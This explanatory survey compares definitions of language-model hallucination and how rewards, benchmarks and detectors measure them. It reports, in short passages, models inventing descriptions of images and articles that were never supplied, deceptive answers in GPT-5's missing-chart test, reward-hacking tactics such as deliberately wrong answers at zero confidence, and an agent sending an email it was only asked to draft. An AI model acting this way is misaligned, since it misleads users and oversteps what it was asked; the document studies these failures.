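The Brier score alone has a serious flaw. When the report is accurate, the average score is 1 − *p* (1 − *p*), which is 0.79 for a question the model gets right 30% of the time and 1 for a question it never gets right. The model could therefore gain by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. To prevent this, the reward also has to pay for correct answers:

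*R = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²*

In 2025, Damani and colleagues trained models on a reward that combined correctness with a Brier score. Che and colleagues later gave a reason for weighting correctness more heavily. They show that if α, the weight on correctness relative to the Brier score, is greater than 1, a better chance of being right always raises the reward.

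With α = 2, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and its average squared error (*Y* − *c*)² fell from 0.27 to 0.22. That error is still high, since a model that always reported 0.69 would have an error of about 0.21 if both figures cover the same questions. A seven-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy of 0.94 and an error of 0.05 in one run. For both models, the researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal activity. They did not test whether the model could state its confidence in words, which is what a user would see.

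The ternary reward and the Brier score both grade answers by whether they are true. If the model guesses the teacher's birthday correctly, the ternary reward gives it +1 and makes that guess more likely. If it repeats the composer's wrong birth year and the grader has the right one, it loses a point even though it had good grounds for its answer. These rewards therefore target unsupported confidence only on average. Across 100 questions on which the model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing gains about 30 points and loses 70, so abstaining scores better. But the model can learn this only if it has some internal sign that distinguishes these questions from those it can answer. The reference answers must also be correct, because a grader that accepts a popular superstition trains the model to be confident in it.

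### A wrong picture of the world

Liu and colleagues object that calibration cannot repair a wrong picture of the world. In their example, a web page has a "Submit" button that is missing from an agent's internal picture of the page. A well-calibrated agent may say that it does not know how to complete the task, which avoids a false claim but leaves the form unsent.

The best reply is that the agent failed to complete the task, which can happen without hallucination. Liu and colleagues grant that a model with an imperfect picture can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Admitting uncertainty also makes the failure easier to fix, since a person can point out the button or the agent can read the page again. Nobody would have known to check if the agent had claimed to have sent the form.

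The reply works only if the agent notices its uncertainty. If a software fault leaves the button out of the page description the agent receives, for example, the agent has good reason to think the page has no such button and will confidently say so. If hallucination means unsupported confidence, this is not one, and only a correct description of the page would help.

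## Hallucination as failure to do what the user asked

An answer can be true, supported by the document and suitably cautious, and still not be what the user asked for. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, call this "intent hallucination". They break a query *q* into a set of requirements, *C*(*q*), each stating one thing the answer must do. An ideal answer depends only on that set. In an intent hallucination, the model answers as if the query had contained a different set, *Ĉ*(*q*), which lacks one of the user's requirements or includes one the user never stated.

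Hao and colleagues take both of their main examples from GPT-4o. In the first, a user asked for three Spanish explorers who had circumnavigated the globe, and the model listed Ferdinand Magellan, adding that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. They class this as an omission, because the model dropped the requirement that the explorers come from Spain. In the second, a user asked for a summary of an article without attaching it, and the model replied "Sure!" and summarized an article that did not exist. They class this as a misinterpretation, because the model responded to a part of the query that it had invented.

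Hao and colleagues describe such answers as factually accurate. That is doubtful for Magellan, who died in the Philippines before his expedition completed the voyage, but a fact-checker who looked only at his birthplace and the flag he sailed under would find no error.

Nobody can observe *Ĉ*(*q*), so in practice an evaluator can only check which requirements the answer meets. A model that misread the query and one that understood it but gave a famous name anyway could produce the same answer. GPT-4o's remark about Portugal suggests that it had registered the requirement. Hao and colleagues saw this often. For example, when asked for festivals celebrated only in England, GPT-4o named Midsummer and mentioned that it is widely celebrated in Scandinavia.

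### Demanding and incomplete requests

Hao and colleagues built FAITHQA, a dataset of 20,068 queries. GPT-4 generated the queries, then a language model checked them, and then human experts did. The 5,000 queries that test for omission ask for lists of things that meet several conditions, or for stories and poems that follow rules such as exactly seven words to a line. Half of these 5,000 have up to four requirements, and the rest have more.

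The other 15,068 queries each lack an input. In some, the model has to judge how well a response answers a query in light of an article, but the researchers removed the query, the response or the article. In others, it has to compare or summarize three news articles but receives only two. The correct reply points out the gap and asks for the missing text or declines. Labels for these queries are unusually reliable because the researchers removed the text themselves and know that any description of it is invented.

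### The Constraint Score

To grade answers, Hao and colleagues have GPT-4o check that the query is complete, split it into requirements, and mark each one as met or not. Requirements about location, time, subject or action are mandatory and have a weight of 3. Qualifiers and quantities have a weight of 2, and anything else, such as an exclusion, has a weight of 1. The score runs from 0 to 10:

*Constraint Score = 10 × weight of the requirements met / weight of all requirements*

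One reasonable way to split the Magellan query is into four weighted requirements: the people listed must be explorers (3), they must be from Spain (3), they must have circumnavigated the globe (3), and there must be three names (2). The weights add up to 11. A list that fails only the Spain requirement loses 3 of those 11 points, so it scores 10 × 8/11 = 7.3, which Hao and colleagues treat as partial success.

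Another query asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century, and excludes anyone born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o offered Magellan again. The weights are now 3 for European explorers, 3 for the voyage, 3 for the date, 2 for the number and 1 for the exclusion. A response that misses only the exclusion scores 10 × 11/12 = 9.2, which counts as strong adherence. The same mistake lowers the score far less because the user phrased the requirement as an exclusion. The formula also deducts nothing for unrequested additions, although the definition covers them.

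To test the Constraint Score, five student annotators scored 1,000 answers to the omission queries. The mean squared difference between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.50, compared with 4.72 when GPT-4o rated each answer directly from 1 to 10. But the annotators were following instructions to compute the Constraint Score themselves, so the result shows that GPT-4o applies the scheme much as people do. It doesn't show that the scheme matches people's own sense of a good answer.

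The table shows how often four models from 2024 earned a full 10, which avoids the problem with weights.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List facts that meet several conditions | 49% | 57% | 37% | 20% |
| Write a story | 38% | 29% | 34% | 8% |
| Write a poem | 40% | 51% | 60% | 7% |
| Judge a response, with one input missing | 9% | 7% | 29% | 23% |
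| Relate three articles, with one missing | 12% | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| Summarize three articles, with one missing | 6% | 4% | 9% | 11% |

Every model did badly when an input was missing, and the small Mistral model did better than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was given only two articles and failed, it usually invented the third. On the lists, adding requirements lowered the share of perfect answers in 16 of 21 comparisons.

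A detector of factual errors would miss many of these failures. Depending on topic and difficulty, 63% to 87% of Llama 3 70B's flawed lists passed a fact check, as did 30% to 64% of GPT-4o's.

### Missing inputs in newer models

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with pictures. They wrote questions about images in 20 fields but supplied no images. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind that evaluators often add to prompts, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it reported disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than a normal result.

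*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for why models report diseases when asked about an image that is absent. Training data pair each question with its image, so nothing in training determines what a model should do without one. The model may then describe the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question, and people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, such as a disease.

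Common benchmarks also reward models for answering questions about images they never received. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six image benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. A developer who selects models by these scores gives a lot of credit for such answers.

According to GPT-5's 2025 system card, a report on its safety tests, OpenAI trained the model's reasoning version directly against this fault. The company removed important content from users' requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. When asked about charts whose images were missing, the model answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. Asadi and colleagues later found high rates, which may mean that this training carries over only partly to other kinds of images, but the two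 tests used different questions and possibly different versions of GPT-5.

Models also invent requirements, which matters when software acts on them. *Intent Engine* (2026) studies 716 requests to run a service on a computer network, which a model must translate into machine-readable settings. A purpose-built system reduced the rate of invented requirements from 0.30 with a plain prompt to 0.008, but the rate of missing or incorrect values fell only from 0.20 to 0.08. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested small recent models on the same task and found overall hallucination rates as low as about 1% with the best prompts. In one remaining error, the user asked to place a service and keep processor use below 40%, and Qwen3.5-9B added a requirement to place it at the edge of the network.

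These faults are harder to detect in a long record of an agent's work. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered real records by inserting unsupported assumptions, tool inputs that did not fit the task, and misread results. The best of 14 models judged whether a record contained such a fault with 72% accuracy in English and 65% in Chinese. The best accuracy on altered factual texts was about 84%. The scoring gives half a point for "uncertain", so a model that always chose that answer would get 50%.

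### Turning requirements into a reward

A list of requirements can also serve as a training signal. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes how to do this for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots:

1. A large model reads several answers of varying quality to a request and writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions about how an answer could fail. It gives each question *i* a weight *w_i* from 0 to 100.
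2. The model being trained writes two answers.
3. The large model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on every question, 25 times over, and the researchers average the results. Where a program can check the requirement, they average in its verdict too.
4. With *s_i* as the score on question *i*, the answer's total is Σ *w_i* *s_i* / Σ *w_i*. The answer with the higher total becomes the preferred one in a preference pair.

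The researchers train on only the 40% of answer pairs that differ most on at least one checklist question. In one example, a user asks for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish, and one answer is a correct translation while the other is a jumble of several languages. Without a checklist, the large model scored both answers 100. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 and the jumble 0, while the program passed both.

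On the InFoBench benchmark, the method raised the share of requirements that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met from 78.1% to 84.1%. On FollowBench, the share of requests for which the model met every requirement rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Neither benchmark tests factual accuracy. If a checklist item is whether an answer names three explorers, an answer with an invented third name gets full credit unless another item covers accuracy and the judge can tell that the name is invented.

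In early experiments, models learned to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added one requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. To meet it, a response must directly address the request, without off-topic material, and suit its context.

*CM2* (2026) extends checklists to agents that use tools over several turns. Its method generates pass-or-fail questions for each turn from existing records of completed tasks, for about ten cents per record.

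*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses the fraction of checklist items met as the reward in reinforcement learning. This lets a model learn from a partly right answer, which would earn nothing under an all-or-nothing reward. But the paper warns that partial credit can also reward incomplete answers. For example, a user might ask an agent to draft a rejection email, and the agent writes a good one but also sends it. If the checklist has ten equally weighted items and only one forbids sending, the agent still earns a reward of 0.9.

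Ordinary checklists can also favor the wrong response when an input is missing. If a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the article, a fabricated summary may pass "Is the summary concise?" and "Does it cover several main points?", while the reply "You haven't attached an article" fails both. A developer has to check that the request is complete before generating the checklist, or separately reward the model for admitting the problem, as OpenAI did.

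### What a grader cannot see

A grader can check only the requirements it is given. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work on a command line, tells its grader to list violations of stated constraints and "not infer unstated constraints." This is reasonable because a grader that guessed would penalize agents for breaking rules nobody had set. But users leave a lot unstated. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) lists "expectation mismatch" among the ways conversations with an assistant go wrong, meaning that the output is plausible but departs from the workflow or conventions the user had assumed.

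Suppose two people each write "Book me a table for Friday", and one wants lunch and the other dinner. A checklist based only on the text would be the same for both, so a dinner booking would get the same reward in either case. Training on that reward can teach the model what most people want, but not which meal a particular user wants. For that, the model would need more information, such as the user's earlier bookings, or it would have to ask.

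Writing checklists from flawed answers helps a little, because a bad answer can reveal a requirement that the user took for granted. In the researchers' own manual comparison of 50 checklists, these scored 82 for comprehensiveness, while checklists taken directly from the request scored 74. GPT-4o, rating a larger set, scored the direct checklists higher, at 69 to 65.

A clarifying question would meet few items on most checklists, so training with checklists may discourage models from asking one. Rewarding every question would encourage them to ask too many. OpenAI counts "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviors it measures in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

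### Meeting the request before checking the document

The user's intent also matters to researchers who mainly want to measure faithfulness to a document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,719 requests, each with a document that the model must use as its only source. In one example, a user supplies a company's annual report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The report fully supports the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", but the answer is useless to the user because it gives none of those reasons.

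A model could get a high faithfulness score by answering every request this way. The benchmark therefore disqualifies answers that do not sufficiently address the request, counting them as inaccurate, and then checks whether the document supports every claim in the remaining answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps both checks with newer judges but describes them in the opposite order, which does not affect the final score because an answer has to pass both.

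Disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the ranks of the top two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8 to 82.9, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 85.6 to 83.6.

The filter catches only the most obvious evasions. Jacovi and colleagues tested their three judges on 450 answers with known labels, and the results imply that each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the inadequate ones. The filter removes an answer only if all three judges reject it, so it would catch at most 19% of inadequate answers. They chose this lenient rule to keep the focus on faithfulness. A developer who used the same filter in a reward would let many vague answers through.

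### Whether intent failure is hallucination

Researchers disagree about whether failing to follow a user's instructions should be called hallucination. Qiu and colleagues define hallucination as conflict with real-world facts or user instructions. *DialFork* (2026) uses "procedural hallucination" for dialogues in which an assistant skips steps or pursues a different goal from the user's. Liu and colleagues treat ignored instructions as a separate error. *HINTBench* (2026) also separates instruction failures from factual errors. It classifies under goal constraints an agent that books a 1,200-yuan hotel for a user with an 800-yuan limit, and under factual constraints an agent that tells a customer a sold-out item is in stock.

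Calling this kind of failure "hallucination" is useful only if a developer learns something from the label that they would not learn from "instruction-following error". Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words and gets 140 accurate ones. The model has not invented anything, and the user can count the words. Retrieval would not help, and abstaining would make things worse. The developer needs a reward that checks the word count, and could work that out from the label "instruction-following error". The model would be making a false claim only if it added "This summary is 98 words long".

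If an article fails to upload and the model invents a summary, a user who has not read the article may have no way of knowing. A fact check may not help, because every sentence in the summary could be true without being in the article. Calling this an "instruction-following error" is misleading because it suggests that the model should have tried harder to produce a summary, when it should have said that it could not. "Hallucination" is the better label because it suggests the right remedy, which is to reward the model for admitting that it cannot summarize the article.

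Liu and colleagues' definition already covers this example because it includes the conversation in the reference, so no broader definition is needed. "Here is a summary of your article" implies that the user supplied an article, and the conversation shows that they did not. The reply is also context-unfaithful, because no supplied text supports it.

Asadi and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for invented details within a real task, such as a false citation in an essay. They argue that the word is wrong for a model that describes a missing image, because the model has invented the basis of the task itself. This distinction is a good reason to check that an input exists before checking claims about it, but most definitions in use cover both cases. OpenAI uses "deception" for answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. That term fits a model that notices the image is missing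 and hides this, but an invented description alone is not enough to show that the model did so.

One workable rule is to count an answer as a hallucination if it asserts or relies on something false about what the user supplied or requested. The invented requirement to place a service at the edge of the network is a hallucination because it misstates the request. The expensive hotel is an instruction-following error, unless the agent reports that it is within budget. A list that presented Magellan as Spanish would contain a hallucination, but GPT-4o's list gives his birthplace as Portugal, so on that point it only fails to follow the instruction.

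## How the same answers score under the four definitions

Suppose a user gives a model a note and writes "Using the note, say where and when Ada Lovelace was born." The note correctly gives London as the place, but gives the year as 1816 instead of 1815. The model could repeat the note, give the true year, report the note's year and correct it, or say "I don't know".

Whether a claim has enough support depends on how sure the model is, so the table below has two columns for unsupported confidence. Assume that the model considers only 1815 and 1816 possible after reading the note, and that it should state a year only if it is more than 50% sure of it. The model is 90% sure of 1815 in one column and 40% sure in the other, which leaves 60% for 1816.

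| Answer | Context-unfaithfulness | Factual error | Unsupported confidence (90% sure of 1815) | Unsupported confidence (40% sure of 1815) | Intent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "London, 1816" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "London, 1815" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "The note says London, 1816, but she was born in 1815" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "I don't know" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

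None of the four answers passes under every definition. "I don't know" fails only because the note contains an answer and the user asked for it. It passes under the confidence definition even when the model is 90% sure, because that definition penalizes only claims stated with more confidence than the model has.

Some of these labels are open to dispute. The corrected answer fails on context because the note contradicts "she was born in 1815", but an annotator who tolerates clearly marked outside knowledge would pass it. It meets the request because the user wrote "using the note", not "using only the note". "London, 1816" is a factual error if an evaluator reads it as "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1816", but not if they read it as "The note gives London, 1816". The model could remove this ambiguity by writing "According to the note, London, 1816", which passes under all four definitions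 but still gives the user the wrong year.

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of four factuality tests from Google DeepMind, includes two that would give "London, 1816" opposite results. The Grounding test requires an answer both to stick to the prompt and to address the request, and only "London, 1816" would pass among the four answers. The Parametric test asks questions without a document and compares each reply with a known answer. If the known answer were 1815, "London, 1816" would be the only reply marked incorrect, because the grader has a separate label for replies that do not attempt an answer.

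### Preference pairs that reverse

The four answers form six possible preference pairs. In four of them, the better answer depends on the definition.

| Pair | First answer is better under | Second answer is better under |
|---|---|---|
| "London, 1816" / "London, 1815" | Context-unfaithfulness, intent failure, unsupported confidence (40%) | Factual error, unsupported confidence (90%) |
| "London, 1816" / the corrected answer | Context-unfaithfulness, unsupported confidence (40%) | Factual error, unsupported confidence (90%) |
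| "London, 1816" / "I don't know" | Intent failure | Factual error, unsupported confidence (90%) |
| The corrected answer / "I don't know" | Intent failure | Context-unfaithfulness, unsupported confidence (40%) |

The order of the other two pairs never reverses. Both the corrected answer and "I don't know" score at least as well as "London, 1815" under every definition. A developer who penalized only hallucinations would therefore never have a reason to prefer the true year to an abstention.

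The ternary reward (+1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong one) provides that reason. When answers are checked against the real world, "London, 1815" scores +1 however sure the model is, so confidence matters only for the average reward over many answers. If the model contradicts 100 notes and is 90% sure each time, about 90 answers should be right and 10 wrong, for an average reward of 0.8. If it is only 40% sure, about 40 should be right and 60 wrong, for an average of −0.2.

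In the second case, copying the note would earn 0.2 on average, because the note's date has a 60% chance of being right. Training on this reward teaches the model to copy a note unless it is confident in a different answer. If the developer used the note as the reference instead, copying it would earn +1 every time.

### How the denominator changes a ranking

Evaluators who agree on every label can still rank two models differently if they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 90 right and 6 wrong, and abstains on 4. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

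| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 6% | 10% |
| Questions the model attempted | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| Questions the model did not answer correctly | 60% | 20% |

Someone who has just received an answer cares about the middle row and should trust Model A more. The bottom row measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer, and by that measure Model B looks three times as good.

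The bottom row can mislead as a measure of unsupported confidence, although it seems the closest to one. Suppose Model A is about 94% sure of each of the 96 answers it gives. If it is well calibrated, about 90 will be right and 6 wrong. Every answer would be justified even under a 90% confidence threshold, but the model still scores 60% on that row.

This rate can also rise as a model improves. Suppose an earlier version of Model A got 50 questions right and 6 wrong, and abstained on 44. Its rate was 6 out of the 50 it did not get right, or 12%. If it then learned the answers to 40 of the questions it had abstained on, its rate would rise to 6 out of 10, or 60%, although it made no new mistakes.

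### AA-Omniscience in autumn 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, uses the denominator in the bottom row. Its factual questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions. Its net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalizes incorrect ones and does not penalize abstentions.

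The next table combines results from that page with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, and the last column shows the score with nine points deducted for each error.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Net score | Score if errors cost nine points |
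|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 | about −30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 | about 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 | about 30 |

Fable is the most accurate model, followed by Opus, Carbon and Argon. Their hallucination rates follow the same order, with Fable's the highest and Argon's the lowest. Fable and Opus are a real example of the contrast between Models A and B, since Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers.

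Which model ranks best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable leads clearly when the penalty is one point. When it is nine points, Argon comes first, and Fable would have scored higher by answering nothing. However, the prompt did not mention the larger penalty, and the models might have abstained more if it had.

OpenAI's newest models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. It also ranks Astra second to Fable in accuracy, so Astra's high hallucination rate comes from guessing on the minority of questions it can't answer correctly.

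A low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rate can also change with reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

Models can become more accurate without guessing more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September, using the previous version of the test, that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was four points higher. The leading companies have also changed since the test launched in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked xAI's Grok 4 first for accuracy and Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, with Claude 4.5 Haiku lowest at 28%. A year later, Anthropic leads on accuracy and Google has the lowest hallucination rates.

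Combining the two measures requires choosing a weight for each. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on this test at 10% of its overall index of model capabilities and "non-hallucination" at 5%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Fable and Carbon each earn about 10 of the 15 available points, but Fable leads by 13 points on the net score.

### Whether models keep their rank

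The cleanest comparison comes from the Multimodal test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which asks questions about images and scores each answer by two rules. For each image, people wrote a list of facts and marked the essential ones. A judge model separately checks whether an answer covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts any listed fact, common knowledge or the image. Missing an essential fact resembles an intent failure, because the answer leaves out part of what the user needed. Most contradictions are false claims.

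In one example, a user wants a detailed description of a mural by the artist Kay Rosen, which shows the first nine letters of the alphabet with the H and I in yellow to spell "HI". The model's answer passes for coverage because it includes all four essential facts. It fails for contradiction because it describes the artist's signature as white and inside the mural, when the signature is black and below it.

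The test covered 15 models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for coverage but sixth for avoiding contradictions. GPT-5 mini ranked eighth for coverage but first for avoiding contradictions. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

The models' rankings differ more between the Grounding and Parametric tests. OpenAI's o3 ranked 4th on Parametric accuracy but 14th on Grounding, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 9th and 2nd. The rank correlation is about 0.3, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were still in the top five on both.

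However, parametric accuracy counts right answers rather than the wrong ones that the definition of factual error concerns. If the models are ranked by their share of wrong answers instead, the correlation with Grounding rises to about 0.4. o3 drops from 4th to 9th because it almost never abstained, and GPT-5 mini moves from 14th to 1st. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions, so it answered only about 16% wrongly, the lowest share of any model. It also answered only 16% correctly, so about half of its attempts were wrong.

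The definitions sometimes agree on which model did better. GPT-5 outperformed o3 on grounding, on both measures of wrong answers and on OpenAI's test with missing charts, although it answered slightly fewer Parametric questions correctly (55.7% against 57.0%).

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded answers that address the request | 36.2% | 69.6% |
| Wrong answers, of all Parametric questions | about 41% | about 31% |
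| Wrong answers, of Parametric questions not answered correctly | about 96% | about 70% |

The Grounding and Parametric tests use different questions, so differences between their rankings reflect the tasks as well as the definitions, and the judges' mistakes also affect them. Before choosing its two Grounding judges, the FACTS team compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. The reported scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the ungrounded answers and wrongly rejected 42 of the grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. A judge that called every answer grounded would have been right about 79% of the time, more often than either, but would have caught no ungrounded answers. Because the judges make so many mistakes, small differences in Grounding rank mean little.

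### Whether detectors keep their rank

Detectors built for different definitions also give different results on the Lovelace answers. An entailment detector rejects "London, 1815", while a detector that searches the web should accept it. Semantic entropy gives both years the same score because it doesn't depend on the model's final answer. If 90% of the samples say 1815 and 10% say 1816, the entropy is 0.33. If the split is 40 to 60, it is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two possible answers. A cutoff of 0.5 would flag both years in the second case and neither in the first.

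Detectors also change rank when the definition stays the same. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors with human labels on five sets of dialogues and questions, all with supplied text. The detectors are now old, but the comparison is unusually broad. The table shows the two detectors scored with weighted F1, on which random guessing earns between 0.50 and 0.56. They are Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogue, and GPT-4 acting as a judge.

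| Dataset | Critic | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU dialogues | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| BEGIN, Topical-Chat dialogues | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| HaluEval, dialogues | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Critic beat GPT-4 on two datasets and did no better than guessing on two others. Its training on dialogue did not help with HaluEval's dialogues, so format alone does not explain the drop in performance. A developer who had tested it only on BEGIN could easily have chosen it over GPT-4. More recent detectors, such as MiniCheck-7B, also perform unevenly across datasets.

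Agreement between detectors can also be misleading. Kulkarni and colleagues found that on two of the BEGIN sets, a consistency checker and a measure of similarity to the source both labeled every answer a hallucination. Because most answers in those sets were hallucinations, the two detectors made the same correct predictions more than 80% of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

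The disagreement was especially clear when models declined to answer, as Google's early Gemma models often did on *TruthfulQA*. The similarity measure gave these models low scores because a refusal has little in common with a reference answer, while Critic and GPT-4 scored them higher. Using the similarity measure as a reward would have trained them to stop saying "I don't know", while using GPT-4's verdicts could have trained them to say it more often.

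## Counterfactual and false premises

The user in the Lovelace example presumably did not know the note was wrong. Other users put false statements into prompts on purpose. Someone who writes "Suppose the capital of France were Lyon" knows it is Paris, and so does a teacher who makes up a passage about Lyon for a reading exercise. But someone who asks "Since Lyon is the capital of France, does the parliament meet there?" may well believe it, so of these three users, only this one needs a correction.

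In the Freedonia example from Liu and colleagues, a user of this last kind says the country is on the east coast above New York, then asks for its capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the east coast, although the retrieved Wikipedia page describes Freedonia as a fictional country from the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. Liu and colleagues label both claims false because the page takes precedence over the user, even though the claim about the coast only repeats what the user said.

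A different prompt can make "Freedstadt" the right answer. The table gives the right answer under each definition for the original prompt and two variants.

| | Supposition | Reading exercise | Mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Suppose Freedonia were a real country that had just moved its capital to Freedstadt. What would its capital be?" | "According to this invented passage, what is the capital of Freedonia?" (The passage names Freedstadt.) | The user says that Freedonia is on the east coast and asks for its capital. (The model also sees the Wikipedia page.) |
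| Context-unfaithfulness | "Freedstadt" | "Freedstadt" | "It has no capital", because the page overrides the user |
| Factual error | "Freedstadt", read as "it would be Freedstadt" | "Freedstadt", read as "the passage says Freedstadt" | "It has no capital" |
| Unsupported confidence | "Freedstadt", stated firmly | "Freedstadt", stated firmly | "It has no capital", as firmly as the page and the model's memory allow |
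| Intent failure | An answer within the supposition | An answer from the passage | A correction, assuming the user wants the truth |

The definitions agree within each column, but it is hard to tell which column a prompt belongs to. The agreement in the last column also depends on the Wikipedia page. Without that page, the only supplied text is the user's message. An entailment detector that treated the message as the source would reject both "Freedonia is fictional" and "Freedstadt", because the message contradicts the first and does not support the second. A checklist that tested only whether the answer names a capital would pass "Freedstadt". A model with no information about Freedonia could justify only the answer "I know of no such country".

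### Reasoning from a supposition

A supposition should override only the knowledge it changes, so the conflict policy "the prompt overrides memory" is too crude. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, ask where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still remember that the tower is in Paris, which the prompt does not mention.

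Some suppositions could not be true in any possible world. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) uses the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number" and asks whether 6 is then divisible by 2. A model could answer no, because 2 is the only even prime, or yes, because 6 is still twice 3. A grader who wants one answer has to decide which parts of arithmetic still hold under the supposition. The paper attributes failures on such questions to purely factual training data. That seems too strong for models trained on the web, where people often reason about things that did not happen. Such text is surely much rarer than plain statements of fact, though.

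Yamin and colleagues told GPT-4o and GPT-5 to assume that one event causes another, then asked them a yes-or-no question about causes. Guessing would score 50%. When the assumption matched what the models already knew, they scored at least 90%. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, they scored between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted what they knew, their scores fell to nearly 50%.

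Part of this drop may come from ambiguity in the questions. In one example, the model must assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand and say whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The intended answer is presumably yes, because deserts have cacti, but a careful person might object that so much rain would still rot them, since the premise doesn't specify what else has changed.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples with explanations raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but helped only slightly with contradictions. To see why, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial set of linked facts, then fine-tuned them on suppositions. In a third of the examples, the supposition was irrelevant to the question, as when someone asks where the Eiffel Tower would be if New York were in Canada. The models first learned the shortcut of repeating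 whatever the supposition named. This gives the right answer, Italy, if the supposition is that Paris is in Italy, but the wrong answer, Canada, if it is that New York is in Canada. The models never did well on the irrelevant suppositions, even though they saw as many of these as of each of the other kinds.

### Making a model more truthful

*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on the conflict between truthfulness and obedience to a premise. It applied methods meant to make a model state what it already knows more accurately, without retraining it, to two Llama 2 chat models that are now obsolete. ITI and TruthX shift the model's internal activity in directions associated with true statements. The other methods change the probabilities of the next token by comparing two sets of predictions. DoLa compares later layers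 with earlier ones, CD compares a larger model with a smaller one, and ICD compares the normal model with a version that has learned to hallucinate.

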